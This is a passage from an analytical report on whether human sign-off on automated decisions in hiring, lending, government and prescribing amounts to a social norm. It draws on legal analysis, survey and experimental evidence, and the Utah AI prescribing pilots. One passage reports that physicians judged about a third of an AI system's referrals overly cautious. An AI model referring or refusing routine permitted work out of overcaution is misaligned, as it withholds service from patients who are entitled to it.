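| Government | EU: significant decisions about individuals, unless an exception applies. From December 2027, remote biometric matches, with possible exemptions for police and border work | UK: most significant decisions that don't use sensitive data | EU and UK: choices without significant effects on anyone, such as the order in which officials open routine files |

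Whether government decisions in the EU legally require human sign-off varies by country, because EU law makes an exception for automated decisions that national law authorises. German law, for instance, lets agencies issue fully automated decisions if a statute permits it and the official would have no discretion. A German agency that still has someone sign such decisions does so by choice, while the same signature might be compulsory in a country without an authorising law.

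We can learn little about norms from the compulsory cases. If an Arizona insurer has a doctor review every denial, we can't tell whether its managers would want this without the law. They might hold both expectations and have a conditional preference, but the legal duty would produce the same conduct even if they had no such expectations or preference. In the other two columns, the organisation could lawfully do without sign-off, so something other than the law must explain why it continues. An insurer that has a doctor sign off on approvals as well as denials is an especially good case to study.

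Even where the law doesn't require sign-off, it may be part of the explanation. In the EU, Article 22 doesn't cover a bank's decision if the bank adds meaningful review, so the bank no longer needs an exception or the safeguards that go with one. California offers employers a similar incentive from 2027. A bank might also keep sign-off because it misunderstands the law or wants one procedure for customers in several countries. And an organisation's freedom doesn't always extend to its staff. A British bank is allowed to automate its loan refusals, but an officer whose contract requires her to sign them isn't free to stop. The expectations that matter may then be those of the head of credit, who decides whether the bank keeps the procedure and whose reference network may consist of her counterparts at other banks.

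### How a law can create expectations

A legal duty can also give people the expectations that make up a social norm. The officer may expect others to comply because they face penalties, which is an empirical expectation. If an elected parliament requires human review, she may also infer that most voters, and perhaps most of her colleagues, think loan applicants should have it. This is a normative expectation, and she could keep it even if a later parliament repealed the law.

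It is hard to show that laws affect norms in this way, because norms also affect laws. People in a country that bans automated refusals may have disapproved of them before the ban. Lane, Nosenzo and Sonderegger (2023), in *Law and Norms*, avoid this problem by studying legal thresholds. Without a drinking age of 18, hardly anyone would see a difference between selling alcohol to someone a month over 18 and selling it to someone a month under. So if judgements change sharply at 18, the law is probably the cause.

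The published study has about 7,000 participants in the UK, the US and China. An earlier version, by Lane, Nosenzo and Sonderegger (2021), describes experiments with about 5,800 people in the UK and China. In its main experiment, 1,248 British participants read short stories about the age of consent, selling alcohol to a youth, carrying undeclared cash through customs, drink-driving and speeding. Each person saw one version of each story, with the conduct either slightly inside or slightly outside the law. They rated the conduct on a four-point scale, which the researchers coded from −1 (very inappropriate) to +1 (very appropriate). Most had a chance to win a £30 bonus if their rating matched the one other people chose most often, which gave them a reason to report what they thought others approved of.

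Just across the threshold, average ratings fell by these amounts, depending on the sample and method:

| Conduct | Fall in rating at the threshold |
|---|---|
| Sex with someone near the age of consent | 0.74 to 0.96 |
| Selling alcohol to a youth | 0.86 to 1.10 |
| Carrying undeclared cash | 0.86 to 0.97 |
| Drink-driving | 0.38 to 0.61 |
| Speeding | 0.27 to 0.78 |

One step on the rating scale is about 0.67, so the first three falls are all larger than one step. The effects for driving were weaker, and among students the estimated jump for speeding wasn't statistically significant.

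Participants might have used the legal limit only as a handy place to divide their answers. To check, Lane and colleagues gave 1,554 people stories that also mentioned an invented limit, such as a petition calling 75 mph the point at which speeding becomes inappropriate. If any prominent number had the same effect, ratings should have fallen there too. Seven of the ten tests showed no significant jump at the invented limit. In two others, the jump was smaller than at the legal limit, and one of these was in the wrong direction. Only one test, on drink-driving, showed a similar effect at both limits. The results also held in an experiment with 248 students in China, where the rule of law is weaker. In *Equal before the (expressive power of) law?*, Goerges, Lane and colleagues (2023) again found that laws shift norms, this time with about 4,000 Americans.

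Signalling public approval is only one way this could happen. Lane and colleagues mention another, that people may think they ought to obey the law as such, and propose a third. In their model, a law changes what an act reveals about the person who does it. Suppose, in a simplified version, that officers' concern for others is spread evenly from 0 to 1. Skipping a review saves an officer effort worth 1.3, but she loses 0.5 in esteem and a further amount equal to her concern for the customer. She skips if her concern is below 0.8, so colleagues who see someone skip will estimate that person's concern at 0.4 on average. If the law adds a fine with an expected cost of 0.3, only officers with concern below 0.5 still skip. Colleagues' estimate then falls to 0.25, so skipping looks worse even though it does no more harm than before. The lost esteem stays at 0.5 because the average concern of those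 who review is always 0.5 higher than that of those who skip.

To test this explanation, the researchers asked a separate group of 2,767 people how trustworthy, honest and altruistic the characters in the stories probably were. In the three stories with the strongest effects, ratings of honesty fell by 0.54 to 0.68 at the legal threshold, while ratings of altruism fell by only 0.24 to 0.34. This supports the idea that people judge someone's character by whether they break the law, but it doesn't rule out the other mechanisms.

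The findings apply only indirectly to sign-off. The stories concern individuals who knowingly break clear rules, whereas Article 22 places a duty on organisations and has no sharp threshold between meaningful and token review. The experiments also measured how participants judged conduct, not whether they changed their own. Participants' own opinions shifted at the thresholds about as much as their guesses about others' opinions. A law on sign-off might therefore change officers' personal normative beliefs as well as their normative expectations, and an officer whose own beliefs had changed might keep signing regardless of what others thought.

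In these results, the law had weaker effects on judgements of driving, where participants thought violations were harder to measure and more likely to be accidental. A missing signature is easy to detect and usually deliberate, unlike a careless reading. If the pattern carries over to sign-off, a legal duty should increase disapproval of an unsigned file more than of an unread one.

### Can a legal duty make review a formality?

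A law requiring sign-off could also weaken the belief that review matters. When sign-off is voluntary, an officer who sees her colleagues sign has some reason to think they value it. Once it is compulsory, they would sign whether or not they valued it, so their signatures are weaker evidence of their views. If managers and inspectors then check only that the signatures are there, she may conclude that nobody expects her to read the files.

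Some evidence suggests that duties of this kind produce empty compliance, such as the unchecked debt notices in Australia's Robodebt scheme. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* describes teams that point to an organisational chart and assume it satisfies the Act's oversight requirement, though this is a practitioner's impression rather than a survey finding. Neither example shows that a legal duty made anyone value review less, and Robodebt's volume targets alone could explain the lapses there.

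Better evidence that formal rules can weaken norms comes from outside automation. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten Israeli day-care centres, six of which introduced a small fine for parents who collected their children late. Lateness roughly doubled at those six and stayed high after they dropped the fine. Parents may have felt obliged to be on time before the fine, then come to see lateness as something they could buy. The result may not apply to sign-off laws, because they require people to follow a rule instead of putting a price on breaking it.

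However, Lane and colleagues cite Funk (2007), who found that turnout fell when four Swiss cantons abolished compulsory voting, even though the fine for not voting had mostly been less than a dollar. The fine was too small to explain much of the earlier turnout, so the duty itself had probably encouraged people to vote. If sign-off is similar, the UK's relaxation could weaken support for human review, even at banks that never feared a penalty.

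There is reasonable evidence that laws can strengthen norms, and some evidence that formal penalties can weaken them, but the claim that compulsory sign-off makes people care less about review is still a conjecture. A researcher could test this by asking bank staff, before and after sign-off becomes compulsory, whether their colleagues would disapprove of an unsigned file and, separately, of an unread one. If the duty makes review a formality, disapproval of unsigned files should hold steady or rise while disapproval of unread files falls.

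## What do employers and lenders do, and what do they think others expect?

Hiring and lending are good places to look for a norm of sign-off, because the law often leaves the organisation a choice. If there is such a norm, recruiters and loan officers should believe that their peers review the machine's recommendations and that their peers think this is right. There is decent evidence on what people in these jobs do and what applicants want from them, but very little on what recruiters and loan officers believe about one another.

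### Who signs off on a hire

Surati, Bellini and Black (2026), in *Resume-ing Control*, divide hiring into five stages: designing the job, finding candidates, screening applications, interviewing and making an offer. Typically a recruiter screens the applications, and the hiring manager who defined the job chooses among the people who get through. Screening decides the outcome for most applicants. In *Key findings* (2026), the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, gives the example of a company that receives about 10,000 applications a year for 100 apprentice and graduate jobs. At four minutes each, one recruiter would need about 17 working weeks to read them all.

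The recruiter's reference network probably includes the other recruiters on her team, the head of recruitment and the hiring managers who receive her candidates. At a staffing agency, it may also include clients. *Introduction and background*, from AEQUITAS, a European project on bias in AI, describes an agency where software ranks the candidates in a database, recruiters review, interview and shortlist them, and the client receives the final selection. Rejected applicants probably matter less to the recruiter, since she seldom meets them and they rarely learn whether anyone read their application.

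### Who reads the rejected applications?

For *Recruitment rewired* (2026), the ICO talked to more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. Most thought their software only supported decisions, because hiring managers had to review the scores and select candidates by hand. But the ICO often saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates.

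In *Meaningful human involvement*, a chapter of the same report, the ICO describes a tool that labels candidates red, amber or green. The manager learned in training that she should review every score, but she concentrates on the green candidates, looks at some of the amber ones and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red candidates' rejections as solely automated, even though a person clicked the button.

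At such an employer, whether anyone reviews an application depends on the score that the review is supposed to check. The manager will discover that the tool overrated some green candidates when she interviews them, but she will never meet the red candidates it underrated. Her experience will therefore give her little reason to doubt its rejections.

The employers volunteered to talk, and the ICO didn't audit them, so we can't tell from its report how common this is. Two industry surveys give rough figures. The ICO cites one by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% of 1,000 British HR and recruitment professionals reported automating rejections entirely. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 survey by Resume Builder, in which 21% of companies rejected applicants without human review. The surveys covered different groups, so the difference between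 the figures isn't evidence of a trend. Both figures may be too low if respondents counted a glance as a review.

The ICO's findings are the closest we have to a test of whether empirical expectations about review are accurate. Employers who told the ICO that their managers considered every candidate were describing what they thought their own staff did, and they were often wrong. However, they had a reason to give this answer, since it put them outside the rules on automated decisions. The answers also came from organisations, so they don't show what one hiring manager thinks the others do.

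### Recruiters who feel in control

In late 2025, Surati and colleagues interviewed 22 American recruiters who had used generative AI in hiring. Most felt that they alone made the decisions, but many rarely checked the AI's work. One recruiter used an AI filter for the initial screening and saw no need to double-check the candidates it removed. Another said she could "almost blindly" advance the 15% of candidates an AI agent had approved, and still felt in control because she was the one responsible.

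The recruiters also used AI to write job descriptions, interview questions and scoring rubrics, and to summarise the interviews. One of them put the AI's summaries in the file for the hiring manager and said that people very seldom went back to the transcript. The hiring manager may assume that the recruiter checked the summary, while the recruiter assumes that the manager will look at the transcript if it matters, in which case both are relying on a review that nobody did.

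Some recruiters thought that AI shouldn't make hiring decisions, which is a personal normative belief. But the pressure they described was to use AI more. One recruiter's company had set a goal for the next year of using AI to be more productive. Others noticed colleagues closing cases faster. These remarks come close to normative and empirical expectations because they describe what managers want and what colleagues do. But they concern using AI, not whether a person should approve its output. A manager can also demand faster hiring without thinking that slow recruiters are doing anything wrong.

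If recruiters also feel that others expect a person to decide, signing without checking would appear to others to satisfy both demands. This could explain why recruiters insist on their authority but seldom use it. It is only a hypothesis, and testing it would require asking recruiters whether their colleagues would object if the AI decided alone.

Recruiters have another reason to keep sign-off. It helps them keep their jobs, so it is rational for them to sign. One interviewee worried about becoming irrelevant, and several stressed that they, unlike AI, could judge whether a candidate fitted the company's culture.

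### Do reviewers change the machine's choices?

Wilson and colleagues tested whether reviewers correct a biased recommendation. Their 528 participants were American adults recruited online, not professional recruiters. In each round, a participant had four minutes to read five résumés and then chose three people to interview. Four of the candidates were equally qualified. Two of these were white, and the other two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. The fifth candidate was clearly unqualified, so anyone who avoided that candidate had to pick more people from one racial group than from the other.

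The table gives the results for high-status jobs. The percentages for participants are estimates from a statistical model.

| AI's recommendations | Share of recommendations favouring white candidates | Chance that a participant picked more white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias towards white candidates | 100% | 90% |
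| Moderate bias against white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias against white candidates | 0% | 9% |

Participants reproduced the AI's bias almost exactly when it was moderate and resisted it only slightly when it was severe. Even people who rated the recommendations as poor changed their choices. But the qualified candidates were equally good, and participants earned the same whomever they chose, so they lost nothing by following the AI. The AI never recommended the unqualified candidate, so we can't tell whether participants would have followed it if it had.

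Professionals with money at stake behaved differently. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment run for the European Commission with 1,411 HR and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each chose 12 times between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers against the clock and played a game in which they could repay a loan or keep the money. The professionals earned more if the person they chose had done more sums or repaid more.

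About two-thirds of the professionals saw recommendations from an AI model. One version of the model ignored gender and nationality, and the other used both and favoured men and Germans. According to Gaudeul and colleagues, the professionals followed the advice in 55% of cases, whichever version they had. Choosing at random between the two applicants would have matched the advice half the time. Most of the professionals would have earned significantly more by always following it. However, the researchers had trained the models on these same applicants, so the advice was probably better than a real employer could expect.

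Even this weak influence passed on bias. Professionals who decided alone favoured women. With the model that ignored gender, this preference disappeared, and with the other model they favoured men.

Several differences between the two experiments could explain why one group followed the AI so closely and the other hardly did. Wilson and colleagues' participants had little time and no good reason to prefer one qualified candidate over another, so the AI's choice was an easy way to decide. The professionals had said beforehand which characteristics they cared about, and they overrode the AI partly to suit those preferences. A recruiter with hundreds of applications has the professionals' experience but is under even more time pressure than the online participants. We therefore can't infer the override rate at a real employer from either experiment.

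They also provide little evidence about norms, since participants had no colleagues who might approve or disapprove. But Gaudeul and colleagues held follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 of the professionals, who saw their role as representing their employer. They put the company's interests first when these conflicted with their own view of fairness. They also wanted more guidance on when to override the AI. Their personal normative beliefs may therefore be a poor guide to what they would do at work.

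There is some evidence that human judgement helps. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) compares three ways of listing candidates on a real recruitment platform: recruiters searching by hand, AI matching, and a combination. The recruiters' lists were fairer by gender than the AI's, and more deliberation was associated with fairer lists. This gives recruiters some reason to believe that careful review does some good, but no reason to think that a quick sign-off does.

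### Do job seekers want a person only to catch mistakes?

In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, most Americans opposed letting AI make final hiring decisions, and about two-thirds said they wouldn't want to apply to an employer that uses AI to help make them (cited in Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2026, *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*). These figures reflect people's own views, and don't show whether people want a human decision for its own sake or only because they expect the machine to make mistakes.

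Wang and colleagues designed a conjoint experiment to find out. In a conjoint experiment, people choose between options whose features vary at random, and researchers use the choices to estimate how much each feature matters. Here, 1,919 American job seekers each compared eight pairs of hiring systems and chose the one they would rather have evaluate them. The systems differed in who made the decision, in the share of qualified applicants they wrongly rejected (10%, 20% or 30%), and in four other features. Each feature changed the chance that people would choose a system by this much, on average:

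| Feature | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| AI suggests and a human decides, instead of AI alone | +28.7 |
| AI screens first and a human decides, instead of AI alone | +25.7 |
| 10% wrongful rejections instead of 30% | +28.5 |
| Human re-review after a rejection | +15.6 |
| Option of a human evaluation from the start | +12.9 |
| Meaningful explanation | +12.8 |
| Independent bias audit | +6.8 |

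Involving a human in the decision was worth about as much to applicants as cutting wrongful rejections by two-thirds.

If applicants cared only about mistakes, they should value human re-review more when mistakes are more common. Suppose they think re-review would reverse half of the system's wrongful rejections. It would then cut an error rate of 30% to 15%, and one of 10% to 5%. In the experiment, each percentage point cut from the error rate made people about 1.4 percentage points more likely to choose a system, so adding re-review should raise that likelihood by about 21 points at the high error rate and 7 at the low one.

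The researchers found no difference close to this 14-point one. They had decided in advance to treat a change of up to 5 points as negligible, and the change for re-review was within 3 points, allowing for statistical uncertainty. The changes for the option of a human evaluation and for the bias audit were also negligible by this standard.

Human involvement in the decision, the feature most like sign-off, did not pass the test. Its advantage over AI alone was 28.5 points at an error rate of 10%, 28.9 at 20% and 23.9 at 30%. The drop of 4.6 points between 10% and 30% was too close to the limit for the researchers to rule out a drop beyond it. They don't conclude that human involvement loses value as errors rise, because the result depends on the statistical method. But applicants who wanted a person only to correct errors should have valued human involvement more at 30% than at 10%, and the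 results show no sign of that.

Another result also suggests that applicants may not care only about mistakes. If the AI screens applicants first, the human never sees those it rejects and so can't correct wrongful rejections. Yet applicants valued this arrangement only 3 points less than one in which the AI merely makes suggestions, and the gap didn't grow with the error rate. They may have overlooked the difference, or they may care more about having a person in charge than about what that person can correct.

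The experiment doesn't rule out every explanation based on errors. Applicants may have thought the error rate already included any corrections by the human, leaving nothing more to correct. Wang and colleagues add that applicants might doubt that appeals work when a system makes many mistakes, or take the offer of an appeal as a sign that the system is better than its stated error rate. The choices were also hypothetical, and applicants gave up nothing to get human review.

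Even if applicants value a human decision for its own sake, the experiment can't show whether this is a moral conviction, a wish for respect or a preference that depends on what other employers do.

The applicants' views can affect sign-off only if recruiters or their managers know and care about them. Employers could easily misjudge those views. On a five-point scale, participants rated the legitimacy of AI hiring at 2.85 on average but their intention to apply to employers that use it at 3.24. An employer that took a large number of applications as approval would therefore overestimate how legitimate applicants consider AI hiring.

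Applicants may misjudge employers too. Revealing Reality's *Understanding public perceptions towards automated decision-making in recruitment* (2025) reports that the 33 British job seekers in its focus groups often thought of decisions as either human or fully automated. Someone who thinks this way and hears that a manager made the decision may not consider that the manager might have clicked through a list of the software's red labels.

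### Who signs off on a loan

*The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), from the Berlin research institute HIIG, describes a process in German banks where a person decides only some applications, unlike the invented loan officer of the earlier sections, who confirms every recommendation. A credit agency's score goes into the bank's own model, which gives each application a green, yellow or red signal. The bank immediately approves green applications and rejects red ones. Yellow ones go to a risk analyst, who reviews the finances and makes the final decision. Front-desk staff can see the score but have no say when the signal is green or red. Most of these systems apply fixed rules, and adaptive AI is still uncommon.

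The analyst's reference network probably consists of other analysts, the head of credit risk, internal auditors and perhaps the officials who supervise the bank. She may also care what front-desk staff think, since they forward cases to her and have to face the customers.

One adviser told HIIG about parents on leave who he had assumed could not get a mortgage. A caseworker called their situation understandable and told him to process the application manually. The adviser may have changed course because of what his colleague thought acceptable, or because he learned that the bank's rules allowed exceptions, so the story is weak evidence of a norm.

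A credit risk expert told HIIG that "it's humans who make the decision" in the end, much as the recruiters did. This is true only of yellow cases, not green or red ones. HIIG also found that no individual or institution had a complete overview of the process, so bank staff could easily be wrong about how often colleagues in other departments review a case.

Automation has gone furthest in small consumer loans. Upstart, an American company whose AI models assess borrowers for more than 100 banks and credit unions, says that over 90% of its loans involve no human intervention by its own staff. PYMNTS's *Upstart Says Originations Leap as Consumer Credit Strength Improves* puts the figure at 91% for the third quarter of 2025. The figure covers only loans that went ahead, not refusals, and doesn't show whether anyone at the partner banks looked at the applications.

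Few American banks automated business lending decisions in 2022, when the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, surveyed about 1,300 banks. According to its *Small Business Lending Survey* (2024), one bank in ten had a system that could partly or fully automate the assessment of some business loans, excluding credit cards. Fewer than one in thirty approved any of these loans automatically, and fewer than one in a hundred would do so for a loan of $250,000. These shares may have risen since.

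Upstart counts loans at a company that specialises in automation, while the FDIC counts banks of every kind, so the contrast between them is weaker than it looks. Many ordinary banks may still have someone approve personal loans too. The evidence on mortgages is much thinner, and we can't infer from the adviser's story how often analysts overrule the model.

### Why would a business loan keep a person?

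Cost and loan size explain much of the difference. Reviewing a large loan doesn't have to take much longer than reviewing a small one, but a mistake costs far more. Suppose each review costs $100, a bad loan loses 60% of its value, and review stops one bad loan for every 200 loans the model would have approved. Review then prevents an average loss of $15 on a $5,000 loan and $750 on a $250,000 loan, so it pays for itself on loans above about $33,000.

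Business loans also depend more on information that is hard to put into numbers. The FDIC gives the example of a loan officer who reads an applicant's business plan and rates it. If such information lets her stop one bad loan in 50 instead of one in 200, review is worthwhile on any loan above about $8,300. A bank could therefore sensibly automate the decision on a $20,000 personal loan but have someone review a business loan of the same size.

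The law doesn't explain the American pattern, since federal law doesn't require a person to decide on either kind of loan. If the law were decisive in the EU, we would expect the opposite pattern, with banks keeping a person on consumer loans and automating loans to companies, because the GDPR's limits on automated decisions protect individuals and not companies. Regulation can even encourage automation, as the risk expert told HIIG that it requires banks to use a rating system.

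The banks in the FDIC's survey considered customer service and relationships among their main advantages over competitors. A bank that keeps loan officers because customers might otherwise leave is acting on a factual belief about its customers. Normative expectations would matter if its managers thought that customers or other bankers would consider it wrong to let a model reject a local business's loan application.

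Cost and information can explain the broad pattern without a norm. Loans on which review loses money would be a better place to look for one. If some banks have a person approve $5,000 loans while others with similar models, costs and customers don't, something else must explain the difference. It might be an expectation, but it could also be caution or habit, so researchers would still have to ask the bankers.

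### Which beliefs has anyone measured?

The table sorts the evidence by the kinds of belief that matter for a social norm.

| | Hiring | Lending |
|---|---|---|
| Practice | Partly known. The ICO found that managers often skip low scorers, but there are no override rates from real employers. | Partly known. Upstart and the FDIC give rates of automation, but there are no override rates for cases that analysts review. |
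| Personal normative beliefs | Job seekers want a human decision. For recruiters, there are only remarks in interviews. | There are a few studies of borrowers and almost nothing on loan officers or analysts. |
| Empirical expectations | Almost empty. Employers told the ICO what their own managers did, and recruiters mentioned colleagues' use of AI. | Empty |
| Normative expectations | Empty for sign-off. Some recruiters reported pressure to use AI. | Empty |

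The borrower studies that Wang and colleagues cite support human involvement less than the hiring experiment does. Lyons and colleagues (2022) found that rejected borrowers cared more about the type and speed of a review than about who carried it out. In a lending vignette by Yurrita and colleagues (2023), adding a human supervisor didn't make the process seem fairer. Wang and colleagues suggest that their own result may differ because the human in their study makes the decision instead of supervising the system. If so, people may care little about a sign-off they know is a formality.

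A project at the Mannheim Centre for European Social Research (MZES) may help fill the empty cells, which we would need in order to decide whether sign-off is a social norm. *Norms and Normative Expectations in Algorithmic Decision-Support Systems* outlines surveys and experiments on what employees and employers expect when algorithms help select staff or set wages, and on how people react when someone breaks a norm. The outline includes no findings.

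To fill the last row of the table, the researchers would have to ask recruiters both whether they think a person should approve every rejection and how many of their colleagues think so.

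## What do doctors and officials do, and what do they think others expect?

Recruiters and loan officers have little evidence of what their peers think of sign-off. Doctors have more, because medical associations and licensing boards publish their views and researchers have tested how clinicians rate colleagues who use AI. In studies of government, researchers have often asked citizens whether they accept automated public decisions, but have rarely asked officials what they expect of one another.

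### Who signs a prescription

Normally a doctor assesses the patient, chooses a drug and signs the prescription, and a pharmacist checks it and dispenses the drug. If software chooses the drug, the doctor's signature becomes a sign-off on the software's choice. Her reference network probably includes the colleagues who refer patients to her, the pharmacists who fill her prescriptions and her licensing board. Patients probably matter more to her than rejected applicants do to a recruiter, because she meets them and they can go to another doctor. Her insurer matters too, but mainly for prudential reasons. Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) notes that the doctor who signs a prescription is normally responsible for any problems the patient has.

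In October 2026, Utah began testing initial prescriptions without that signature. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports that the state approved an AI system from the company Nolla Health to prescribe acne treatments, from $4.99 a month. Patients verify their identity, fill in a questionnaire and scan their face from five angles. Within about 15 minutes, the system produces a treatment plan and, if appropriate, a prescription. It handles only topical treatments, such as creams, and passes other cases to the company's clinicians, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*.

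Physicians do less at each successive stage of the pilot, according to Nolla's own announcement, quoted in ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026).

| Stage | Patients | What physicians do | Kind of oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 100 | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before it reaches the patient | Sign-off |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | Review after the decision |
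| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case with an escalation or a side effect | Supervision |

The first stage lasts at least four weeks and the second at least eight. To move on, Nolla needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. The pilot started on 5 October, so the third stage can't begin before 28 December 2026.

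### What would other doctors learn from the pilot?

Suppose a doctor elsewhere in Utah follows the pilot in the news. During the first stage, she learns that AI can draft a prescription but doctors still approve it. This is stricter than usual, since an ordinary prescription needs only one doctor. She has no reason to change her empirical expectation that a doctor approves every prescription.

The second stage contradicts that expectation. The state allows a patient to use a cream for a week before any doctor looks at the case. But the doctor can keep believing that her colleagues want someone to look at every case, because someone still does. In the third stage, about nine in ten routine prescriptions never reach a physician. If the physicians who work with Nolla seem comfortable with this, and nobody the doctor respects objects, she may start to doubt that her colleagues think individual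 review is necessary. Her normative expectation would then weaken too.

The conditions for moving between stages could also influence the doctor. They imply that sign-off is a safety check that a good enough system no longer needs. A doctor who signs because she thinks review catches errors can accept this, but one who thinks she owes patients a human decision can't, however often physicians agree with the AI. Even if sign-off is only a safety check, meeting the conditions is little evidence about rare harms. If 3% of patients suffered a serious adverse event, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none among the first 100.

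All this is a guess about how doctors would react. Any effect so far is probably small, because the pilot covers a few hundred patients of one app and many doctors may not consider the physicians behind an acne app part of their reference network. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the state's permission is not an endorsement, and Nolla may not advertise it as one. Doctors could still take it as a sign of approval, much as people seem to take a law as a sign of what others think.

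### How often do reviewing doctors disagree with the AI?

In an earlier Utah pilot, a system from Doctronic has processed renewal requests for about 190 common medications since January 2026. Physicians review its output in advance for the first 250 patients and afterwards for the next 1,000, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that physicians were still reviewing every case in advance seven months after the launch.

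In the first five months of Utah's AI prescribing pilot, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of these recommendations. In the other 9%, they wanted more information, such as laboratory results, and a second physician reviewed the case. At least one of the two physicians found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. The AI referred the remaining 28% of requests to a physician, and physicians considered 31% of these referrals overly cautious. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* quotes the state's comment that overcaution is "appropriate and welcome" in a new system.

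The reviewers questioned about one recommendation in eleven, so they weren't approving everything. But the sample was small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians and knew the state would see the results, so they may have been more careful than a busy doctor in an ordinary clinic. The figures also don't show who was right when a physician and the AI disagreed. In most cases, the second physician thought the first had asked for information unnecessarily. Whether the AI met a target like Nolla's 95% would therefore depend on whether the state counted agreement as 91% or 97%.

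Older evidence suggests that doctors often ignore software that interrupts them. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006) reviewed studies of alerts that appear while a doctor is prescribing, and found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of them. These doctors had already chosen a drug and wanted to continue, whereas a doctor who signs off on an AI's choice has to do extra work to disagree. In both cases the easiest thing is to click and move on, so a high override rate is no better evidence of careful review than a low one.

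A doctor's name may remain on prescription renewals even after doctors stop reviewing them. In Drug Topics' *Utah Launches Pilot Program for AI Chatbot to Renew Prescriptions* (2026), the pharmacy professor David Nau explains that the AI will decide independently in the pilot's later phases, but the prescription will still list a Doctronic physician as the prescriber. Pharmacists will know that the AI made the decision, because the state requires a label on automated renewals. The patient's usual doctor won't hear about the renewal unless she looks for it, and if she sees only the prescriber's name, she may assume that a colleague reviewed it. Practice could therefore change a great deal before most doctors' empirical expectations did.

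### What the profession officially expects

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter asking the state to suspend the renewal pilot, which they had learned of only after it started. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called overseeing refills "a task reserved for properly licensed medical practitioners". Its reasons were mostly factual beliefs, for example that each refill requires someone to check for side effects and new drug interactions. Good enough evidence that the AI does these checks well should therefore weaken the board's case, unless its members also think that only a doctor has the right to decide.

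The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) argued that the pilot already met the standard of care because a licensed physician was reviewing every renewal. Officials were relying on a step that the pilot aims to remove, which suggests that they expected physician review to reassure the board, whatever they thought of it themselves. The board only advises the state, so it couldn't stop the pilot, but officials later set up a joint working group with it and involved some of its members in developing the Nolla pilot.

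The American Medical Association (AMA) and the American College of Physicians have also warned against AI prescriptions, according to Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026). In the AMA's *AMA policies to ensure AI supports—not replaces—physician judgment*, delegates call for AI to assist doctors without making decisions on its own. They also oppose letting it replace a physician's review when an insurer decides what to cover.

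These statements give a doctor some reason to think that other doctors want a person to decide. But the doctor may discount them, because a vote by delegates isn't a survey of doctors and a professional body has an interest in protecting its members' work.

In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 1,692 physicians rated what would help them adopt AI tools in their practice. They rated proof of safety, data privacy and malpractice cover above recommendations from peers or leaders. They also ranked clear rules on liability first among regulations that would increase their trust. These answers fit a rational response better than a social norm. But the questions were about adopting tools, most of which currently summarise research or help with paperwork, and not about who should approve a treatment. Doctors may also underestimate how much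 their colleagues influence them.

### How clinicians rate colleagues who use AI

Yang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making*, tested what clinicians think of a colleague who relies on AI. In August and September 2024, 276 clinicians at Johns Hopkins, an American hospital system, each read one version of a story about a doctor who prescribes a new drug to a patient with diabetes. In one version the doctor uses no AI, in another she uses generative AI as her main tool for the decision, and in a third she uses it only to verify her own decision. These are the average ratings:

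| Rating | No AI | AI verifies the doctor's decision | AI is the main tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical skill (1 to 7) | 5.93 | 4.99 | 3.79 |
| Overall competence (1 to 7) | 5.99 | 4.94 | 3.71 |
| Healthcare experience (1 to 5) | 4.48 | 3.72 | 3.08 |

The doctor recommended the same drug in every version, but participants rated her skill more than two points lower when she relied on AI. When she used it only for verification, the drop was slightly less than half as large. Participants still rated AI's usefulness for accurate assessments at 4.30 out of 7, slightly above the midpoint, and that of a version customised for their institution at 4.96.

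Under sign-off, the machine recommends and the doctor checks, which is closer to the version in which AI is the main tool than to the one in which it verifies the doctor's decision. Clinicians may therefore look down on a colleague whose job is mostly to approve an AI's choices. But the AI didn't prescribe alone in any version, so we can't tell whether clinicians would think even less of a doctor who let it do so.

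A clinician can think that a colleague is less skilled without thinking that she broke a rule, so a low rating for skill does not necessarily mean disapproval. Yang and colleagues also measured the participants' own opinions, not what they expected other clinicians to think. Asking participants to guess the average rating would have measured a belief about others, but only about the doctor's reputation. To measure a normative expectation, the study would have had to ask what participants expected other clinicians to think the doctor *should* have done.

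If doctors expect ratings like these, they have a reason to keep quiet about using AI, and their colleagues will underestimate how common it is. The experiment didn't test this. Its participants were also volunteers from a single hospital system, which invited about 4,000 people. Opinions may have changed since 2024. In the AMA's surveys, the share of doctors who thought AI helped them care for patients rose from 65% in 2023 to 76% in 2026.

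### What patients want from their doctors

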